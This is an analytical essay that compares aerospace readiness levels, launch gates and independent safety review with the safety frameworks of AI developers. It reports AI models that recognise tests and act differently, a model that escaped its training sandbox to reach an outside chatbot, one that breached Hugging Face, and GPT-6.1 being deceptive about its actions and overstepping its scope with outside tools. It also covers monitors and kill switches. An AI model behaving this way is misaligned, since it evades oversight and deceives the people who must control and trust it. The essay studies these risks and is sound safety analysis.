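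At Level 5 the team opened a website where people could view the previous night's meteors and check the model's identifications. Feedback from these users led to a better training technique at Level 6. At Level 7 the team had to fit the model into a camera system that other organisations had started years earlier.

At Level 8 the team tried using the model to label a decade of unlabelled recordings, and scores rose slightly. The team sent that method back to Level 7 for the next version so that the rest of the system could go ahead. Once the system was in use, monitoring had to account for unexpected local conditions, such as fireflies in Australia and New Zealand, which the model mistook for meteors.

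The example shows how the reviews caught ordinary mistakes, but Lavin and colleagues are describing their own projects and have no comparison group, so it can't establish that the scale caused the success. The task was also well defined, and wrong answers had only minor consequences.

### Adding trust

The US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, developed a scale for spacecraft that make some of their own decisions. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) describes the scale, which grades a system from 1 to 9 on readiness and separately on trust. Trust has to rise with readiness so that people don't put too much confidence in an immature system or waste a mature one.

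The trust grade depends on who finds the system's performance acceptable and understandable. At Levels 1 and 2 that is the designer, and at Levels 3 and 4 a tester provides an independent check. Levels 5 to 8 require the same judgment from an operator, first in simulation and eventually in real operations, including conditions known to cause errors. Level 9 requires it from the whole community of operators.

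In a hypothetical example, a neural network learns by trial and error to dock one satellite with another. By Level 3, its designers recognise that they can't fully inspect the network's reasoning, so they add run-time assurance, a separate program that monitors for danger and can take over. At Level 7, a real satellite in orbit practises docking with one simulated on the ground, so the two can't collide.

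A frontier model would score low on the trust scale. Even Level 2 requires a system's performance to be "traceable and logical" to the designer, and developers can't trace most of how a large model produces an answer. Run-time assurance is also harder to build for a frontier model. A docking monitor can check distance and speed, but no comparable measurements show that a conversation about microbiology is becoming dangerous.

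The scale was unfinished in 2022. Hobbs and colleagues expected further research to refine the trust levels, and their description of software maturity at Level 7 repeats the one at Level 3 word for word, presumably by mistake.

### AI Safety Levels

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels are numbered like readiness levels, but they are based on biosafety levels and rise with the harm a model could do and the protection it needs. A higher readiness level means that a technology has more evidence behind it and is closer to use.

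A model can be far along one scale but not the other. The OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face was already dangerous, even though it was unreleased and therefore immature by NASA's standards.

Anthropic has also narrowed the meaning of its levels. The label at first covered both models and safeguards, but in October 2024 Anthropic redefined it to mean only the technical and operational measures for training and deploying models safely. In March 2025 the company dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level in advance because, according to the changelog of its current policy, capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

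The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), version 3.0, further reduced the role of its AI Safety Levels. Anthropic still uses the levels to describe the safeguards it has in place. For more capable models, it now considers a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" and prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue about the risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place in time. Under version 3.0, Anthropic commits to a delay only in scenarios that depend on competitors, for example if it has a clear lead. Version 3.4, released in July 2026, kept the same note on the levels.

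The change is reasonable if nobody knows yet which controls will work. But an argument is harder for an outsider to check than the numbered list of safeguards was.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. Such a model may behave well in the test and differently in use. If it does, the test is not a relevant environment in Mankins's terms, because the model's behavior depends partly on whether it takes the situation to be real, and the test does not reproduce that condition.

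Space engineers rely on flight software behaving the same way in a test as in a real mission. In the docking example, the real satellite responds to the simulated one as if it were there. A later test keeps two real satellites 50 kilometres apart while each behaves as though the gap were 1 kilometre. If the software could detect that the target or the distance was simulated, and flew more carefully as a result, neither test would show how it flies near a real target.

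In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic declined to guarantee that it could keep making a strong case against sabotage by its models, because AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". Anthropic also wants outside reviewers who know how evaluations can mislead. The policy doesn't estimate how often models recognise tests. Evaluators can count the trials in which a model says it is being tested, but that count is only a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without saying so.

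How often a model recognises that it is being tested affects how much the tests can show. In a hypothetical example, evaluators run 1,000 independent trials and see no sabotage. As a rule of thumb, they can then be 95% confident that the true rate of sabotage is below 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3%. If the model recognised 800 of those trials as tests and behaved well because of it, only 200 are informative and the limit rises to 3 ÷ 200, or 1.5%. If it recognised all 1,000, the trials put no limit on what it does in real use, and more trials of the same kind would not help. The evaluators may not know how many trials the model recognised.

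Shadow testing, which means running a new model on live inputs without acting on its outputs, would make it somewhat harder for the model to recognize a test, because real inputs contain fewer signs of one. Lavin and colleagues recommend it at Level 8, and NASA introduced a science-targeting program on its Mars rovers in a similar way. But if nothing the model proposes takes effect, evaluators see only its first step, and an AI agent needs many steps to break into a network. Also, few ordinary users create the situations that evaluators worry about.

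### When the model keeps changing

A readiness level applies to a particular design. Mankins allows for bug fixes in roughly the first 30 days of a mission, but a planned upgrade, such as a new engine, starts over at the level its own evidence supports. Hobbs and colleagues note that NASA's one-time qualification likewise holds only while the design stays the same.

Frontier models change too often for this approach. Ford could spend ten years bringing voice controls to Level 8 before it put them in a Jaguar, but AI companies may adjust a model even between releases. Under the machine learning scale, each adjustment would send the model back to Level 7 or earlier. Lavin and colleagues cite a saying about machine learning systems that "changing anything changes everything". The whole model would have to go back because retraining can alter behaviour unrelated to what developers meant to improve.

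Some of the work carries over from one model to the next. At Level 7, the team assembles a fixed dataset for comparing each model with its successors, and it can reuse its monitoring tools and integration tests. A developer could therefore have a mature testing process even though none of its models stays in use long enough to mature. Such a process would catch abilities that got worse. It would help less with new abilities, which are the main concern with frontier models, because the old tests don't cover them.

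### Grading the safeguards

No frontier developer appears to grade its models on a readiness scale, and METR's comparison of twelve safety frameworks does not list such a scale among their common elements. Companies do hold reviews between stages of development, but passing one does not give a model a readiness level that everyone defines the same way.

The scale might be more useful for safeguards than for models. A filter that blocks questions about weapons has a specific purpose, and developers can test it against determined attackers before they depend on it. The rule about the least mature part would then apply to the model and its safeguards together, so a capable model with an untested filter would get a low grade.

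GAO's advice would also apply here, and it would be demanding. For models that could automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic's February 2026 policy includes plans for "moonshot R&D for security", a search for ambitious and possibly unconventional defences against the best-resourced attackers. An unconventional defence that nobody has yet built is probably at Level 2 or 3, about where the Army's submunition started. In that position, the managers whom GAO held up as examples could either wait for the technology to mature or reduce the product's requirements.

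## Go/no-go gates and launch criteria

A readiness level records how far engineers have proven a technology, but someone still has to decide whether to proceed. They make that decision at a go/no-go gate, which work may not pass until it meets stated conditions. Space launches have the most familiar gates, partly because a rocket can't be recalled after liftoff.

### Approving a launch

Approval for a space shuttle launch began weeks in advance. Each contractor reviewed its own hardware and reported to the NASA centre in charge of it, the centres reported to the shuttle programme, and the programme reported to headquarters. The last meeting in this chain was the flight readiness review, about two weeks before launch. Managers responsible for the boosters, the orbiter and the other main parts explained what had changed since the previous flight and which problems were still unresolved. Each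 manager then certified that their part was ready, so a manager with doubts had to either raise them or certify something they didn't believe.

During the countdown, the launch team follows launch commit criteria, which are limits on conditions that sensors or observers can measure. Engineers write them long before launch day, when no crew is waiting on the pad. At Cape Canaveral, the team must wait 30 minutes after lightning occurs within 10 nautical miles of the pad or the flight path, unless a defined exception applies. Anyone who wants to launch sooner has to show that an exception applies, so a forecaster who sees lightning in that range doesn't have to persuade anyone that the storm is dangerous.

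Shortly before launch, the official running the countdown asks each station in turn whether it is "go" or "no-go". The stations include propulsion, guidance, weather and range safety, whose officers can destroy a rocket that veers off course. A single "no-go" pauses the countdown, and an engineer who sees trouble between these polls can also call a hold. The poll lets people stop the launch for reasons the written criteria don't cover.

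Computers ran the last minutes of space shuttle countdowns because they could check readings against limits faster than people could. In August 1994, they shut down Endeavour's engines 1.9 seconds before its planned liftoff because a turbopump was running too hot, and the shuttle launched six weeks later.

When a launch can't meet a requirement that managers think is stricter than necessary, they can grant a waiver. This keeps a badly written rule from grounding a sound vehicle, but a rule that managers waive every time no longer limits launches.

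### 53 degrees

Challenger passed through all of these gates. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between its booster segments against hot gas, and cold rubber is slower to fill a gap. On the evening of 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast, engineers at the booster maker, Morton Thiokol, spoke by teleconference with NASA managers. On the coldest earlier launch, with the seals at 53°F, more gas had leaked past them than on any other. The engineers advised against launching below 53°F, and Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, backed them.

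NASA's managers objected that the evidence was inconsistent, since gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch commit criterion on the eve of a launch. Thiokol then conferred in private for about half an hour. A senior executive told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation over their engineers' objections. The top NASA officials who approved the launch never heard about the dispute.

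The reversal also shifted the burden of proof. In a readiness review, a contractor has to show that its hardware is safe, so doubt is a reason to wait. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that they instead had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe" that night. They couldn't, because no shuttle had launched in such cold.

Their case was stronger than their charts showed. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, looked at all the earlier flights, not only those with damaged seals. All four launches at 63°F or below had seal damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of the 24 flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300.

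Challenger's launch criteria set a minimum air temperature of 31°F, and the air was at 36°F at liftoff. Although this limit was fixed in advance, it did not protect the crew because it didn't measure the hazard. NASA had also placed a formal constraint on launches in 1985 because of seal damage, but waived it for every flight that followed, including this one.

### OpenAI's release gate

In May, OpenAI (2026) said its Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. The gate in the framework's April 2025 edition starts with automated tests. For each test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" beforehand, a score that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level. Staff collect the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold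 or ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial or an attempt by experts to misuse the model.

If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the model could cause severe harm, what protects against each route, how well those protections work and how much risk remains. The advisory group can then recommend deployment, request more evidence or find the safeguards inadequate.

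An indicative threshold resembles a launch commit criterion in that OpenAI sets it before the test. It is less binding, because a test score over the threshold is only one input to what the framework calls "holistic judgment", whereas a lightning strike within the distance limit stops a launch countdown.

The burden of proof also differs between the two reports. The group may recommend deployment only if it is confident that the safeguards are sufficient, the same burden as in a flight readiness review. At the earlier step, scores below the indicative thresholds can be enough for the group to conclude that the model isn't dangerous and recommend no further action. A weak test could therefore let a model skip the stricter step. OpenAI acknowledges that test results are a lower bound on a model's abilities and tells the group to account for this.

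The advisory group can't stop a release, because leadership, overseen by a board committee, may reject its advice. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the first edition, compared this with Challenger, where engineers could object to the launch but not veto it. It proposed that a risky deployment require approval from four groups, each with a "big red button" for emergencies. The comparison is fair with respect to formal powers, but the advisory group consists of company leaders, who are presumably harder to ignore than a contractor's engineers on the phone.

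The framework's firmest rule requires OpenAI to halt further development if a model reaches the Critical threshold, until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 edition contained no such standard, and OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached the threshold. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards and prepared a new edition. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, and on 3 September it began releasing Astra, which it had just rated Critical for cybersecurity, to selected customers. Outsiders can't use the 2025 edition to check whether Astra's safeguards were good enough, because it has no Critical standard.

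### Gates before release

A gate at release can't prevent harm that a model causes during training. The safety reviews between stages, which OpenAI described on 18 November 2026, start earlier. During research, reviewers rely mostly on isolation and monitoring, because they don't yet know how the model behaves. As the model gains access to more systems, they have to rely more on its own behaviour. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the protections are enough for what the model can do and access. However, these decisions only "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so the post doesn't establish who has to approve each one.

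OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September would add a gate inside the research stage by requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The guidelines also give each senior reviewer a veto, which is the closest equivalent to a launch poll among OpenAI's gates. If four reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of spotting a bad decision, the chance that at least one would stop it would be 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%, compared with 50% for a single decision-maker. The benefit shrinks if all four rely on the same misleading test results.

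The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported two further measures. Developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and set "blocking thresholds" for it, and a serious alert should page someone on call and automatically pause the affected run. These measures have the form of commit criteria because a measurement stops the work without debate. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI was still working on a framework to formalise them.

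### Two and a half hours, then 35 seconds

A week before those guidelines came out, an automatic stop failed at OpenAI. In August, eWeek reported, the company had adopted a rule to halt a run if staff could not clear an alert within 30 minutes. On 20 September, a research model in training got around the internet restrictions in its sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it, and reached an outside chatbot.

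The monitoring system raised an alert, and a human reviewer acknowledged it. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the run continued until staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI said the failure of the automatic stop led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". If the August rule applied to this run, the delay was about five times as long as the rule allowed.

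OpenAI responded with a stop command called Control Room, announced on 9 November. Raj (2026) explained in *Stopped in 35 secs* that a researcher must obtain an identification number for each job. Each time the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the number is still authorised. After a stop instruction, the number is no longer authorised, and the model produces nothing more for that job. The stop doesn't depend on the job's own code, which matters because researchers write and change that code constantly.

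Control Room takes up to 35 seconds to act because it stores recent authorisations to cope with the volume of requests. It is designed to block all requests if it breaks down. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reported that this already applied to frontier research and would soon cover the rest. OpenAI also keeps checking for models running outside the system.

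The 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitoring model orders a stop. In September the total delay was about 9,000 seconds, and much of it seems to have been spent working out whether to stop. Control Room could cut the last step to 35 seconds without shortening the rest of the delay. To shorten that too, OpenAI would have to let the monitor act alone under conditions written in advance, as the shuttle's computers did with the hot turbopump. OpenAI has given the monitor the power to order a stop. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that OpenAI had published neither independent test results nor figures on how often it uses the command or how many stops were false alarms, so how well the arrangement works is unknown.

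### The pauses of 2026

Developers stopped work several times in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* covers the August pauses. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported how long the September pause lasted, and The Insider reported the date training resumed. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported Anthropic's delay, based on TechCrunch's coverage.

| Developer and work | Date | Length | Stated reason |
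|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment | Announced 18 August | Two weeks | Stronger safeguards after the Hugging Face breach |
| OpenAI, largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold until 28 August | Start date not given | Stronger safeguards and a new framework |
| OpenAI, training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days | A model reached the internet during training |
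| Anthropic, pre-training of new frontier models | Reported 1 December | Six weeks | Not given; Anthropic called it independent of any security incident |

These pauses show that a frontier developer can stop its most important work, and OpenAI cut its models off from the live internet before it resumed in October. But the pauses followed incidents in which the model had already done what the safeguards were supposed to prevent, so they resemble grounding a fleet after an accident more than holding a countdown.

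### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI came closer to a no-go when it announced on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

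*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes further details that Jain gave the Wall Street Journal. GPT-6.1 was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken. It was also more likely to continue with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Jain described a trade-off between staying in scope and avoiding "laziness", meaning giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 was less lazy than earlier models, so part of what made it more useful may also have made it overstep.

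OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 was separate from its September pause, which covered other models. The company still hoped to reuse the base model for further training. Sam Altman described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business, since users wouldn't have liked the model. That makes it hard to tell whether a safety gate stopped GPT-6.1 or OpenAI decided not to ship a poor product. thezvi found the reasons compelling and credited OpenAI for announcing them loudly when Anthropic's latest model had a clear edge.

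### A bar without a number

A launch director who pauses a countdown because of lightning can cite the 10-mile limit. Jain named the areas in which GPT-6.1 fell short, but not the required standard or how far below it the model fell. Nobody outside OpenAI could check the decision, and more importantly, nobody could use it to predict the next one. OpenAI has since published system cards for GPT-6.2, which describe the model's tests and safeguards. The tests cover circumventing restrictions and misleading users, which are similar to GPT-6.1's faults.

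Developers have reasons to rely on judgement. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that nobody can put a model in every possible situation, so a score is only a proxy. Decisions on training and release therefore also draw on observations from real use, controlled experiments and AI agents that search for misbehaviour. Anthropic gave up prespecified tests in October 2024 because, according to its policy's changelog, they might miss new risks or be stricter than necessary, and its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve in advance. Anthropic's requirement to show that a model was far enough below a threshold at least kept the burden of proof on whoever wanted to proceed.

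Still, GPT-6.1's faults were relative to an earlier model, and developers could write a numeric rule for that kind of comparison. In a study that OpenAI reports in the same post, models that often reasoned about how they were being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might expect. But models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. A test can therefore be useful for comparing two models even if it gets the absolute rate of misbehaviour wrong.

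Suppose a released model oversteps its instructions in 20 of 2,000 test tasks and its successor does so in 40. (These figures are invented.) The rates are 1% and 2%, and the standard error of the difference is

√(0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 2,000 + 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 0.0038, or 0.38 percentage points.

The one-point increase is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A developer could decide before training the successor that any increase above two standard errors means no-go.

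That rule would also need a fixed ceiling. A successor that overstepped in 32 tasks would pass, because the increase is only about 1.7 standard errors. If that model then became the baseline, the next one could overstep in 46 tasks and pass too. The rate would have more than doubled in two releases without a no-go. A ceiling of 30 tasks, set at the start, would have stopped the first successor.

Challenger shows the danger of relying on a numerical limit alone, since the air temperature was within its limit. Launch teams use fixed criteria for the dangers they have foreseen and a go/no-go poll for everything else. OpenAI's reviews and vetoes could form the basis of a poll, but apart from the blocking thresholds and alert rules, it has published little that would stop a model automatically. Reviewers who have only their judgement are in roughly the position Lund was in at the teleconference,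 when he could not point to an agreed limit for the seals.

### If a rival goes first

Both OpenAI and Anthropic also account for competitors in their rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its required safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These are serious conditions, though OpenAI decides whether it has met them. They also allow safeguards to weaken gradually, because OpenAI's can remain slightly better than a competitor's while both get worse.

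Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it replaced its pledge to pause with commitments that depend on what competitors do. It justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful set the pace and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier, which could leave the world less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation hadn't yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

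The new commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic provisionally defines as those that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
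| All competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it does |
| A competitor is close and can't make a strong safety argument | No commitment to delay |

A third commitment, to match a competitor's better safeguard if it would cost no more, doesn't necessarily involve a delay. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk others already impose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. This is a stronger check than the usual approval by the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

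The publication Transformer headlined its report on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". The difficulty is in the last row of the table, a close race with a careless competitor, when a developer would lose most by pausing and the danger may also be greatest. If every developer adopted the same policy, two evenly matched companies with weak safeguards could both continue, each correctly saying that the other hadn't stopped. However, Anthropic's argument has no real counterpart in a launch countdown, because holding one rocket protects its crew whatever happens on the next pad, while a developer that pauses is still exposed to everyone else's models.

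The value of a lone pause depends on whether others would respond to it. After the GPT-6.1 decision, thezvi suggested that Anthropic should reciprocate by withholding its own largest models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released another upgrade or someone else caught up. This proposal also depends on what competitors do, but it rewards restraint. OpenAI made a related argument in November, citing the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers paused for days or weeks in 2026 without such standards, but that is weak evidence about what they would do if pausing meant losing a year.

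InfoCom reported that OpenAI has complained about making these choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards, and Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario it is in. OpenAI may not relax a safeguard without confirmation about a rival, so a lack of information leaves the stricter rule in force. Anthropic's policy, however, doesn't oblige it to delay unless it has strong evidence about its rivals.

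## Independent review and technical authority

No NASA safety staff took part in the teleconference on the night before the Challenger launch. The inquiry into the accident recommended a safety office with direct authority across the agency, independent of the programmes it oversaw. NASA created an office in July 1986 but did not give its head that authority. Safety staff still depended on the programmes and field centres for funding in 2003, when NASA lost a second shuttle and another seven people.

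### Columbia

Columbia launched on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds after liftoff, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers estimating the damage asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but shuttle managers refused. The engineers had to rely on a computer model, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry and the shuttle broke up.

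The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that managers had reversed the burden of proof: engineers had to show that the shuttle was in danger, without the pictures that could have shown it. Boisjoly and his colleagues had been in much the same position before the Challenger launch in 1986.

The board blamed both the managers and the way NASA organised and funded safety. Each programme bought safety services from a NASA centre, and its budget affected how much it could buy, so the safety experts' jobs depended on the programme they were checking. Government auditors had criticised this arrangement in 1990 and recommended central funding, which NASA never introduced. One division chief at the Johnson Space Center held four roles across the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters, and had to give an independent assessment of his own work before each launch.

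NASA tracked 4,222 possible component failures that would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and it had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, or 77%. It had left more than 36% of those waivers, at least 1,160, unreviewed for ten years.

The board compared NASA with organisations that had better records. In the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which began after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, a programme manager can't relax a safety requirement alone. The engineers responsible for the requirement and a separate organisation that checks compliance must both agree. The Air Force relied on the Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research centre, to follow each rocket from design requirements to flight and certify in a letter that it was ready. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for those launches, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. Independent checking probably explains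 only part of that difference, because the Air Force was launching very expensive satellites and had other reasons to be careful.

In recommendation R7.5-1, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board asked NASA to create an independent technical authority for the shuttle. In Warwick's report on the findings, board member Stephen Turcotte said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The authority's engineers would own the technical requirements, and only they could waive them. They would also decide what counted as an anomaly, which mattered because shuttle managers had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem. Before each launch, they would independently verify that the shuttle was ready. Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

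### What NASA changed

NASA set up an Engineering and Safety Center in 2003. By 2004, according to NASA, its specialists were providing independent testing, analysis and review across the agency. The centre gives programmes a second opinion but has no authority over their requirements, so NASA also made its chief engineer the technical authority, who delegated power over particular specialties to individual engineers.

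NASA revised this system in 2006. Technical authority now runs from the heads of engineering, safety and health at headquarters to staff at the centres, whom NASA still funds separately from the programmes. However, these staff no longer decide on waivers alone. A programme manager can propose to accept a safety risk, but the technical authorities must formally agree. Disagreements go up the hierarchy, if necessary to NASA's administrator.

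The new system had an early test in June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after Columbia. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded a "no-go" because foam could still come off parts of the fuel tank. Administrator Michael Griffin decided to launch anyway. The two men did not appeal, since the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The shuttle returned safely in July.

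The objection reached the top of the agency in writing, which had not happened with Challenger, but it did not stop the launch. The shuttle's later record doesn't show whether the reform worked. NASA lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights and none in the next 22. If the risk had stayed at 2 ÷ 113 per flight, the chance of 22 safe flights would still have been (1 − 2/113)²², or about 68%.

### The 737 MAX

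The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work, because it can't hire enough engineers to do all of it. The FAA once appointed those employees itself, and they reported to it. In 2009, Boeing received a broader form of delegation that let the company choose and manage them. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA eventually delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing.

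The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push its nose down without a command from the pilots. The early design could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time, but during flight testing in 2016 Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees and extended the software to low speeds. The FAA officials who set pilot training requirements did not know about the extension and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and faulty readings led to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

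Boeing's engineers had the expertise and access to find this problem, but they worked for the company whose schedule was at stake. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents reported possible undue pressure from managers over safety approvals. In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the people a manufacturer picks for this work and set penalties for managers who interfere with them.

### Four questions about a reviewer

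These cases suggest four questions to ask about anyone who reviews a dangerous project:

- Who appoints the reviewer? Boeing chose the people who acted for the FAA.
- Who pays? The shuttle programme bought its own safety checks.
- What can the reviewer see? The Columbia engineers had no pictures of the wing, and FAA officials didn't know what MCAS had become.
- What can the reviewer stop? Scolese and O'Connor could record an objection, but Griffin could overrule them.

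Reviewers need both independence and access to information, and having one doesn't make up for lacking the other. The Columbia engineers would still have needed pictures of the shuttle even if headquarters had paid them. Boeing's engineers had access to the design, but they weren't independent because they worked for Boeing.

The questions matter for AI because, as Brundage (2026) argues, outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate. They have to trust either the developer or a reviewer.

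### Reviewers inside the companies

According to thezvi, OpenAI's September guidelines have the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist approve training runs. The research lead is responsible for getting the run done, so the lead's approval isn't independent in the Columbia board's sense. The head of safety is closer to a technical authority, but all three work for the same chief executive. thezvi would add the company's board and some ordinary technical staff, so that the vetoes don't all belong to one level of management.

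OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is less exposed to schedule pressure. It belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company, and its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the committee can require safeguards and halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own release criteria. Kolter does not sit on the for-profit company's board, but he can attend its meetings and see the safety information it receives.

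On paper, the committee has the strongest power of any of these reviewers to stop a release, but it is hard to tell how it uses that power. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. The nonprofit also owns a large stake in OpenAI, so a long delay would cost it money.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust hold no shares in the company, choose their own successors and can appoint a majority of the company's directors. The Trust must approve any decision to go ahead that is based mainly on the risk from competitors. Otherwise, its main power is to replace directors, which is slow when a release may be days away. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

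Neither company has a body like the one in R7.5-1, whose engineers are responsible for the requirements and any waivers. When Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause, it rewrote a requirement that it had to meet itself. Turcotte objected to the same arrangement at NASA.

### Outsiders by invitation

Under its February 2026 policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months to explain why it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. It aims to have credible outsiders review these reports. Once its models can do the work of top research teams, it plans a review by at least one "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested external party".

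Anthropic chooses the reviewers, who get the Risk Report with few or no redactions and publish their opinion of it. Their review could expose a weak argument, but they may not learn about evidence that Anthropic left out of the report. They are also limited in what they can prevent, because an unfavourable review would often come after release. A Risk Report covers models that are already public when it appears, plus some that are in use only inside the company.

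Dario Amodei's pledge of 12 September 2026 would give outsiders much better access. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) quotes him promising third-party evaluators "permanent, employee-level access," and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator with that access could learn of a change like the one to MCAS when engineers made it, rather than from the next report.

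People who work inside a company for years can lose their objectivity about it. The Columbia board had this concern about quality inspectors who worked in the shuttle's processing division. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every nuclear plant and limits how long each one can stay at a site. AI developers could copy that rule with little effort.

In December, Amodei proposed legally requiring embedded evaluators and suggested bank supervision as a model, according to Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*. Under his proposal, the evaluators could be government staff or work for government-licensed private organisations. Licensing would take at least part of the choice of evaluator away from the developer. The article doesn't mention any evaluators already working under the September pledge.

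### Audits in law and by agreement

California's Senate Bill 53, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't require them to hire any. An earlier draft required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. Illinois law does require outside audits. Even a required audit may not be independent if the developer can pick the auditor and decide whether to renew the contract.

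Six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. It provides for an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, so an auditor who found a serious problem would have to rely on the company to act, or on public pressure.

Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would require outside review. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an early version, in which evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and its models. Evaluators would have to report certain kinds of imminent risk to the department within 72 hours of finding them.

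The bill sets much stricter conditions for stopping a model. Only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington for an order. It would need to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. This puts the burden of proof on the people who think something is wrong, as NASA did in 2003, although courts have good reasons to make the government justify closing down a product. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents the labs have disclosed caused harm on that scale, so past near misses might not have been enough for an order. The bill would also override some state laws on outside evaluation.

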